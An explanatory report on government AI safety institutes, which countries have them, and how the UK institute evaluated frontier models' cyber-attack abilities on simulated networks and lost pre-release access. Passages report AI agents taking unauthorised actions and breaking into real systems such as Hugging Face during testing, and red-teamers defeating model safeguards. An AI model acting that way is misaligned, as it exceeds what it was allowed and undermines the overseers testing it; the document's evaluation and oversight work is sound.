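# National models of AI safety oversight, and the countries without a safety institute

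## What is an AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body with a mandate to evaluate advanced AI models. Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A few companies build them. The United Kingdom opened the first institute in November 2023. The United States and Japan followed within months, and other governments have since adopted looser versions, some under names without the word "safety". The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

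An institute is only one way for a state to oversee AI. Some governments write duties for developers into law, some rely on administrative control or voluntary accords, and many have no dedicated body. All of them need someone outside the company that built a given model to know what it can do, and this need led Britain to set up its institute.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair a new British taskforce on AI, the department that housed it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to take the job. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described this in its first progress report, and said it was hiring because it worried that AI companies would be "marking their own homework" unless a neutral third party developed the tests.

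The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament, makes the case for such an institute more fully. Developers test their models, but to no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems take place inside the companies, and no one outside them, including governments, can verify the results. Only governments can run some tests, because those that touch national security may require very sensitive knowledge. Ministers who do not understand the technology will also struggle to write good rules for it.

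This is an argument for expertise, but it doesn't settle whether the experts need legal powers. A minister could accept all of it and still conclude that the country needed a regulator. The British government held back from regulating because it wanted evidence first and thought that early or overly broad regulation could damage innovation, as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) explains.

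In 2026 developers told a House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that the evidence showed companies still apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

### From a taskforce to a network, 2023–2024

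British ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. By then it had recruited researchers who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had also promised it deep access to their models.

The taskforce became an institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the summit's general declaration on AI safety. A smaller meeting on the second day produced an agreement on testing new models before and after deployment. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was absent that day and did not endorse the testing agreement, as the Inquirer reported in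 *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. Participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating, and the text places no legal duty on any company to hand over a model.

Britain launched its institute the same day and already had partnerships with the new US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore, according to the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, US and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers.

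At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, cooperation expanded beyond a few bilateral partnerships. The ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from which the network of institutes grew. The summit's main declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supported safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A government could therefore honour the declaration without building anything like the British institute, which is one reason institutes are hard to count.

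### What an institute does

Araujo and colleagues describe three functions (research, standards and cooperation) and treat evaluation as the activity that runs through all of them.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described how it evaluates models. Staff can begin with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow and help them decide what to test further. Experts in a field then "red-team" the model by trying to draw out dangerous abilities and break its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test models that can make longer plans and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. The institute could not test every released model, so it chose models by their estimated risk, judged roughly from the computing power used in training and how accessible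 the model was expected to be.

Its early test results need a lot of interpretation. For one cyber study, experts at the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack into separate tasks and compared models with human experts on each. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but the study had no baseline for people working without a model, so this conclusion rests on expert judgement. A simpler test used 101 microbiology questions. Language models' accuracy on these rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, though answering such questions is not the same as doing harm in a laboratory. The safeguard tests gave the clearest results, as basic prompting techniques broke the protections immediately.

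Tests can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but evaluators who don't find one may have missed it. Institutes therefore also research better ways to test systems, as well as ideas such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

In their standards work, staff turn what they learn into guidance for others. The US institute's 2024 draft on misuse of powerful models, for instance, covered how to list likely threats, define risk thresholds and guard against model theft. Institutes can also share software, as the British institute did by releasing its testing platform, Inspect, for anyone to use.

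The last function is exchange with other governments, including secondments, joint tests and shared results, so that governments can divide the work. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to use evaluations by partners abroad. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies tell one another directly, so an institute can also pass information between them.

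### What an institute cannot do

An institute normally cannot block a release, impose a fine or compel a developer to give access. The British institute's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. The British institute has declined to certify any system as "safe", and in 2024 described itself as a "secondary check" on developers.

Britain's institute depends on "the goodwill of frontier labs" for access to models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite the understanding reached at Bletchley about six months earlier. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) notes that sending queries to a finished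 model through a company's interface may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. Testers may need to see the model's internal workings, or the version that existed before its final tuning. A developer can therefore say it cooperates while offering only query access.

Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from staying small, expert and free of the procedures that come with legal power, and that they avoided some political fights. They also suggest that companies cooperate partly because they fear tougher enforcement if they refuse. If so, voluntary access works best while legislation remains a credible threat, and a government that rules it out weakens its institute. When asked about compulsory independent assessments in April 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan still described the UK institute's role as building evidence for government decisions (Parallel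 Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A regulator, by contrast, applies legal obligations, and the state can penalise those who breach them. The two roles can overlap, as they do in the EU AI Office. The Office has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task and that others build on) and represents the EU among the institutes. It can also request information from model providers and impose sanctions.

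A standards body writes procedures for a whole industry and can do so without examining any one company's unreleased model. The distinction between standards bodies and safety institutes is blurry too. The US government placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some critics complain that institutes duplicate existing standards bodies.

An advisory council advises ministers but does not run tests. The British taskforce had one whose members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's research team did the testing.

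### Four questions for comparing national systems

Names are a poor guide to what a body can do, and a country may divide the work among several. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who examines the model? It may be the developer's own staff, a private auditor, an institute, a regulator or nobody.
2. On what legal authority? The examiner may have only the developer's consent, or may act under a binding duty.
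3. At what point in the model's life? An examination can take place during training, while the company uses the model internally, shortly before release or afterwards. Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test before release.
4. What follows from a bad finding? The range runs from a private warning to a compulsory fix, a fine or a ban.

An oversight system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, an institute may get early access to a model but have no power to act on what it finds, while a regulator that can impose heavy fines may first learn of a problem from news reports.

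### One dangerous model under two systems

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in a month. With its help, a person of modest skill can map a company's network, find an unpatched flaw and write working code to exploit it.

In a hypothetical case under a voluntary system, a developer gives a safety institute two weeks of access to a model. Automated tests show that the model is unusually strong on cyber tasks, so staff run an uplift study comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine. Only those with the model break into the practice networks. Red-teamers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. The institute reports these results to the developer and warns ministers.

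The developer then decides how to respond. It may delay the release, strengthen the safeguards and ask for a second round of tests, or it may limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers. It may also dispute the finding and release on schedule. The institute can publish some of its results, subject to commercial and national-security secrecy, and ministers can put pressure on the developer. If the developer had refused access at the start, the institute would have had no finding.

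Under the kind of law that British MPs proposed in November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. The developer of the same model would have to produce safety evidence before release, and a regulator separate from the institute could demand independent verification. The evaluators would run the same tests and get the same results, but the regulator could delay or prohibit the release, and a developer that released the model anyway would break the law. The regulator could also suspend the service later if a risk emerged that the developer could not control.

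The testing is the same in both versions, so a country with a strong law still needs people who can do it. With a law, somebody must also define how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and the committee puts missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. A developer contesting such a limit would probably point out that the institute itself, in 2024, called safety testing a "nascent science" with almost no established standards. Companies based in the United States and China also develop most of the leading models. A British regulator might keep such a model off the British market, but it could hardly stop a release elsewhere. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone needs to run a copy, no regulator can reliably recall it.

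Both versions of the example also place the examination shortly before release, which can be too late. During 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own, had reached real systems without permission during testing. After one such case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ministers were asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. By 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of "huge risks" from models that were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026). By then, the Commons committee wanted legal safeguards to begin while developers were still training and testing their models.

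## Which countries have an institute, and which do not?

Eight countries appear to have a working safety institute in early December 2026: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union has evaluators too, but they work in an office that also enforces the law. Germany has decided to build an institute, but there is no confirmation that it has opened. A more generous count reaches fifteen by including countries on the basis of announcements, press reports or, in one case, only membership of an international network.

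### A test for counting

A body counts as an institute if a government has given it a mandate that includes technical evaluation of advanced models and has already committed staff or money to it. A body that also enforces the law goes in a separate group because companies deal with a regulator on different terms.

Identifying safety institutes by name would give the wrong answer, even within one country. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and the economics institute studies how AI affects jobs, productivity and growth. Neither counts as a safety institute, because neither has the job of finding out what a frontier model can do.

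The condition about staff or money excludes institutes that have only been promised. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, written soon after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, placed Germany in a "second wave" of emerging institutes, but Germany's National Security Council did not decide to set one up until more than a year later.

Japan is harder to classify because its institute planned to do no research and development of its own. It counts here because the criterion is what a body is assigned to do. If the criterion were proof that staff run their own tests on frontier models, Japan might be excluded.

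### The count in early December 2026

The table covers the seventeen jurisdictions discussed most often in this context. A dash means that no reliable figure or date was found, which does not necessarily mean that the government declined to publish one. The British entry has the best support, since its status is based on government pages from July to November 2026. The evidence for most other countries is older or less direct.

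| Jurisdiction | Body and host | Founding date | Status, with date of latest evidence | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office | 2 November 2023 | Operating, 30 November 2026 | £360 million in total by May 2026, a further £120 million from October; over 100 technical staff |
| United States | US CAISI, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | November 2023 (announcement) | Operating, May 2026 | About $10 million for 2026; staff – |
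| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal innovation ministry | November 2024 | Operating, July 2026 | C$50 million over five years; staff – |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA); host – | – | Operating, July 2026 | – |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute; host – | – | Operating, July 2026 | – |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | January or February 2024 | Operating, July 2026 (network member) | – |
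| South Korea | AI safety institute; host – | – | Operating on thin evidence, August 2026 | – |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 25 November 2025 (announcement) | New, May 2026 | A$29.9 million (unverified); staff – |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | May 2024 | Operating as a regulator with a safety unit | – |
| China | Similar body; host – | – | In existence according to the press, May 2026 | – |
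| India | Similar body; host – | – | In existence according to the press, May 2026 | – |
| Germany | German AI Security Institute; host – | 2026 (decision) | No confirmed opening | – |
| Brazil | Institute for environmental uses of AI; host – | February 2025 (announcement) | No confirmed opening | – |
| Israel | – | – | On a list of emerging institutes, 2025 | – |
| Kenya | – | – | Network member, no institute confirmed | – |
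| Italy | – | – | None found | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | None found | – |

### Eight working institutes

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the British AI Security Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The government's page for the institute now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. Its new department also includes an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. That taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services, and is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce from which the institute grew. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

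*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that The Indian Express published in May 2026, put the British institute's government funding at £360 million, or about $480 million. Australian campaigners gave a figure of £66 million a year in a 2025 release on EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement*. If the second figure is right, the first must cover several years. HM Treasury added £120 million in October 2026 but did not say what period the money covers.

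A further £27 million goes through the institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of that, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had made grants to 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026, so it shouldn't be counted as spending on the institute's own testing.

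The AI Security Institute's home page lists "over 100 technical staff", while the newspaper reported roughly 100 employees in all, so at least one figure is inexact. Kore and Dhawan's 2025 overview repeats an older figure of about 30 researchers, which describes the team around mid-2024.

The American institute has a much smaller budget than the British one. The Indian Express put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. The British £360 million covers more than one year, but the annual figure of £66 million comes to about $88 million at the article's exchange rate, nearly nine times the American sum. The United States has stayed in the network of institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the members' agreed practices for automated testing. Its title uses the name the network adopted when it dropped the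 word "safety".

Canada's C$50 million covers five years, so C$10 million a year is the fairer comparison with the American figure. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives the five-year span and a founding date of November 2024, and places the institute in the innovation ministry, with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research as a research partner. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) gives the same sum and describes the institute as part of a national strategy that also covers commercialisation and standards. OMFIF also places Japan's institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency and dates it to January 2024, a month earlier than other accounts do.

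Canada, France and Singapore have all left recent evidence that their institutes do technical work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers that accompanied a network meeting in Seoul that July:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system as people would use it, as opposed to the model alone. It covered how to build realistic test environments and when to use human judges.
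- Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods. They should still hold back test questions on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how they broke a model's safeguards.
- France's INESIA asked what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. Its advice was to begin with the decision that a test will inform, run light tests, and go deeper only where these find something.

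These papers describe methods and don't report how many frontier models each institute has tested, or whether it had access to any of them before release. Even the host of France's institute is unclear. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison apparently published in 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, names the computer science institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory LNE as the French bodies.

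South Korea's institute belongs to the network, but its resources are hard to trace. A search in August 2026, described on the personal site veda.ng, found no single page with both the institute's headcount and the cash released to it. The site also warned against mistaking a larger pot of public money for the institute's own budget. The network met in Seoul in July, but members had gone there for a machine-learning conference, so the location is weak evidence about the Korean institute.

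Australia is the newest of the eight. Its government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, reported that it would open in early 2026 and work alongside existing regulators. By 20 February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed it as a partner in the Alignment Project, and in May The Indian Express counted it among the institutes that governments had formed. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, gives its budget as A$29.9 million and says the government was looking for a general manager and a head of safety research and testing around the turn of the year. If the budget exists, Australia passes the test, though this doesn't establish whether the institute's staff have yet evaluated a frontier model.

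### Institutes that governments have promised

Germany has the firmest plan. Its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided in 2026 to set up a body that will analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, with particular attention to cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports the decision and says an industry association wants the body to follow the British model as closely as possible. A council decision is a stronger commitment than a statement in a summit speech, but Germany does not count as having an institute until the government commits staff or money.

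Brazil's promise is weaker. According to Kore and Dhawan, it announced an institute at the Paris summit in February 2025 with a focus on environmental applications. Even if the institute opened, it would probably fail the test, because using AI to protect forests, for example, is different work from testing what a frontier model can do. The only support for Israel's entry is that Kore and Dhawan list it among the countries with emerging institutes.

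India is somewhere between promising an institute and having a working one. In 2025, Kore and Dhawan described it as part of the second wave, and a year later The Indian Express wrote that India had formed an institute similar to Britain's. This is good evidence that something exists, but it doesn't establish that India has people testing advanced models, which is the condition that matters most. The network's joint papers don't establish this either, because India is not a member.

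### Similar bodies that are not institutes

The EU AI Office, which dates from May 2024, meets all three conditions and is left out of the main count only because it can penalise companies. Few bodies both test and enforce. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They found that almost every evaluation body in these jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its findings.

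Legal power has not guaranteed the EU access to models. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the EU was still trying to obtain frontier models for cybersecurity testing, with no official confirmation of an arrangement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The Indian Express also counts China among the countries with an institute like Britain's. China's body is part of a domestic system in which the state has other ways to control developers, so the two are only partly comparable. China is not a member of the network.

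### Countries where no institute has turned up

Neither the network's membership list nor the list in The Indian Express includes Italy, Taiwan or the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey). Both lists also omit Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Peru, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

This check is equally shallow for all fifteen countries, because it compares two lists without searching each government's own pages. The newspaper's list also leaves out South Korea, which has an institute, so a country's absence from that list doesn't show that it has none. The most we can conclude from the two lists is therefore "none found". Even that is a weak finding for a large government such as Russia's or Saudi Arabia's, which has many agencies and publishes little in English.

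Confirming that a country has no institute takes a lot more work. When Schwab and colleagues mapped legal provisions on general-purpose AI, they recorded a confirmed absence only after reading the primary texts and asking people with local knowledge to verify the findings for each jurisdiction. Their results also suggest that a search for the words "AI safety institute" could miss a body that does similar work, because four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A government may have given the task to an existing telecoms regulator or standards agency.

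Governments without an institute may still be working on AI regulation. Schwab and colleagues found that Nigeria and Kenya were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members.

### Why published counts disagree

In May 2026 The Indian Express named nine countries with institutes, counting Britain and the United States. Seven of the nine are among the network's ten members. The other two, China and India, are outside the network. The newspaper left out three members, the EU, Kenya and South Korea.

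The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed it in November 2024 and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership was the same in July 2026.

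A government without an institute can join the network by sending officials from some other office. The network's mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, refers to "AI safety institutes and offices". People often read this list of members as a list of institutes, and the members encourage that reading. The AI Security Institute, for example, wrote that the network "brings together Institutes globally" and then gave all ten names.

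A country can belong to the network without having an institute, as Australia did. It was a founding member in November 2024 and announced its institute a year later. The membership list the UK government published on 9 December 2025 included Australia, though Lundie had written four days earlier that the Australian institute was still only a plan. Kenya's membership therefore can't establish that it has an institute, and no host, budget or published test has turned up. Kore and Dhawan recognize this distinction with a separate category for "network members without formal institutes".

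Italy and Germany signed the Seoul statement of intent, but they are represented in the network only through the EU's membership. A count of Seoul signatories would include Italy and leave out Kenya, and a count of network members would do the reverse. Neither count would show whether anyone in Italy or Kenya tests models.

Institutes that have only been announced also get added to lists, and they stay there for a long time. Someone making a later count can easily rely on an overview from early 2025 that mentions Germany and Brazil, and may not notice that the German institute was only an idea at the time.

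The next table starts with the strictest rule and relaxes it one step at a time.

| What it takes to count | Countries or bodies added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work or a budget of its own on record for 2026 | Canada, France, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | 5 |
| The three conditions, accepting weaker evidence of staff or money | Australia, Japan, South Korea | 8 |
| Regulators with a testing unit also count | EU AI Office | 9 |
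| A press report that an institute exists is enough | China, India | 11 |
| A formal government decision is enough | Germany | 12 |
| An announcement or a place on a list of emerging institutes is enough | Brazil, Israel | 14 |
| Network membership is enough | Kenya | 15 |

A count of eight is the most useful for comparing countries, though it could easily change. It would rise to nine or ten if Indian or Chinese government documents showed a staffed team that tests advanced models, and fall to seven if Australia's institute turned out to have a name and a few job openings but no funding. The increase from eight to fifteen is less informative because it comes almost entirely from accepting weaker kinds of evidence.

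### The pattern by region and income

Four of the eight institutes are in Asia and the Pacific, two are in Europe and two are in North America. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. All eight countries are rich. India, Brazil and Kenya, which are middle-income, count only under looser criteria.

In 2025, Kore and Dhawan noted the same concentration in "Western and high-income Asian nations" and were concerned about who sets the standards. If rich countries develop most of the tests, the tests may miss harms that depend on language or local conditions. A poorer country that joins the network without money or technical staff may also have little influence on the network's work. Kenya is a fair example of the risk, since it is the network's only African member and has no confirmed institute.

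The Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could all afford an institute on the Canadian scale, so money can't fully explain why some countries don't have one. EU membership probably explains some of the gaps in Europe, because a Dutch or Italian minister can point to the AI Office and ask why the country should pay for a second team. France still built its own institute, and Germany intends to.

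Whether a country has a frontier developer doesn't explain the pattern either. Most of the eight institutes have to examine models from abroad. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both use less computing power than frontier developers.

The eight also have very unequal access to AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public over fears about its hacking ability. According to The Indian Express, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after the announcement.

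## How do institutes without legal powers work?

An institute without legal powers works by agreement with developers. A developer hands over a model, and the institute's staff test it, tell the developer what they found, and then publish part of the results. UK AISI is the best-documented case. Its dealings with Anthropic over the Mythos models in 2026 include one of its most useful evaluations and its first serious loss of access.

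### One evaluation, from access to publication

UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026. Public descriptions of these agreements are short. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that it has "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That description does not specify how many days the testers get, which version of a model they see or whether the developer can object to publication.

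Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It isn't clear when British testers first had access to it. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used both Mythos and Fable, a sibling model, before their release, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. But by then Anthropic had also released Mythos 5, so the minister may have meant that model instead of the Preview.

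The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that started with puzzles and moved on to simulated networks. In the puzzles, called capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". On the harder tasks, each model got five runs of up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

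A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines, so the institute built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the full attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

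Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a better guide to how Mythos Preview compared with older models, since every attempt contributes to it. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

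The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Staff told the model to attack and gave it network access, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given network access, but did not claim that it could break into well-defended ones.

The conclusion is modest but useful, because people disagreed about whether to believe Anthropic. Sceptics argued that the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe, as the research group Epoch AI noted in its review of the evidence. The British results gave both sides figures that didn't come from Anthropic.

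The next steps, private feedback and the developer's fixes, mostly happen out of public view. The published evaluation of Mythos Preview covers neither. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-deployment work, so developers presumably hear much more than the public does. But that figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the developers fixed, or whether any company delayed a release because of one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but it announced that restriction along with the model, and the evaluation contains no evidence that British findings prompted it.

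What happened outside the company is easier to see. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep thorough logs, and it referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, for help. The UK government also cited the institute's work in an open letter telling business leaders to plan for rapid gains in AI capabilities over the following year. None of this requires power over a developer, and a warning to the likely victims is useful even if the developer does nothing.

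### Building a harder test

The April evaluation came with a prediction that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy the first time staff used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

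Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike a typical exercise, it has no planted attack path. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its defences, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems. Staff gave the models this goal and no other guidance. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

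Newspapers led with GPT-6.2 Astra's time of about five hours, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the run cost $50. That run was unusually fast, as the medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for the same model, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the median costs are small for taking over a hardened network.

As with Mythos, several conditions limit what the result shows. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no human defenders were watching. Staff had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling",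 since better tools and larger budgets might improve the scores. The router error would tend to raise the scores and the limited budgets to lower them, but the published results don't show by how much.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings before the public did. The institute also wrote to him that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will suffice for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Few technical bodies have that kind of access to a prime minister. Even so, Burnham kept to the voluntary approach on testing. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

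### From safety to security

The institute's emphasis changed when it was renamed in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics objected to dropping the focus on bias, which already affects people when employers or public services use AI to make decisions. The new name also raised the question of whether the government still cared about accidents and loss of control, which involve no hostile person.

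Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the government's reasons in a letter placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that harm may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks and could not ignore them. This answers the worry about loss of control well, but it does not help people whose complaint was about discrimination.

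The institute's work since then supports Kyle's first point. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The AI Security Institute has also published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. Its safety work therefore continued under the new name, although cyber evaluations have received most of the attention in 2026.

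The new emphasis may have had a drawback that few people discussed at the time. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in an answer on Parallel Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community. Once governments treat a model's hacking ability as a security matter, they have a reason to control which foreign agencies can examine the model.

### The access dispute of September 2026

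On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. UK AISI had not tested it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

De Zoete confirmed this in his letter to MPs, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every company's models. Anthropic's own announcement said Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. The company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

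Anthropic did not publicly explain why it kept its latest Claude model from the British institute before release, and the reason remains unconfirmed. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

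A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model". If so, either American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British received it, or the policy had exceptions.

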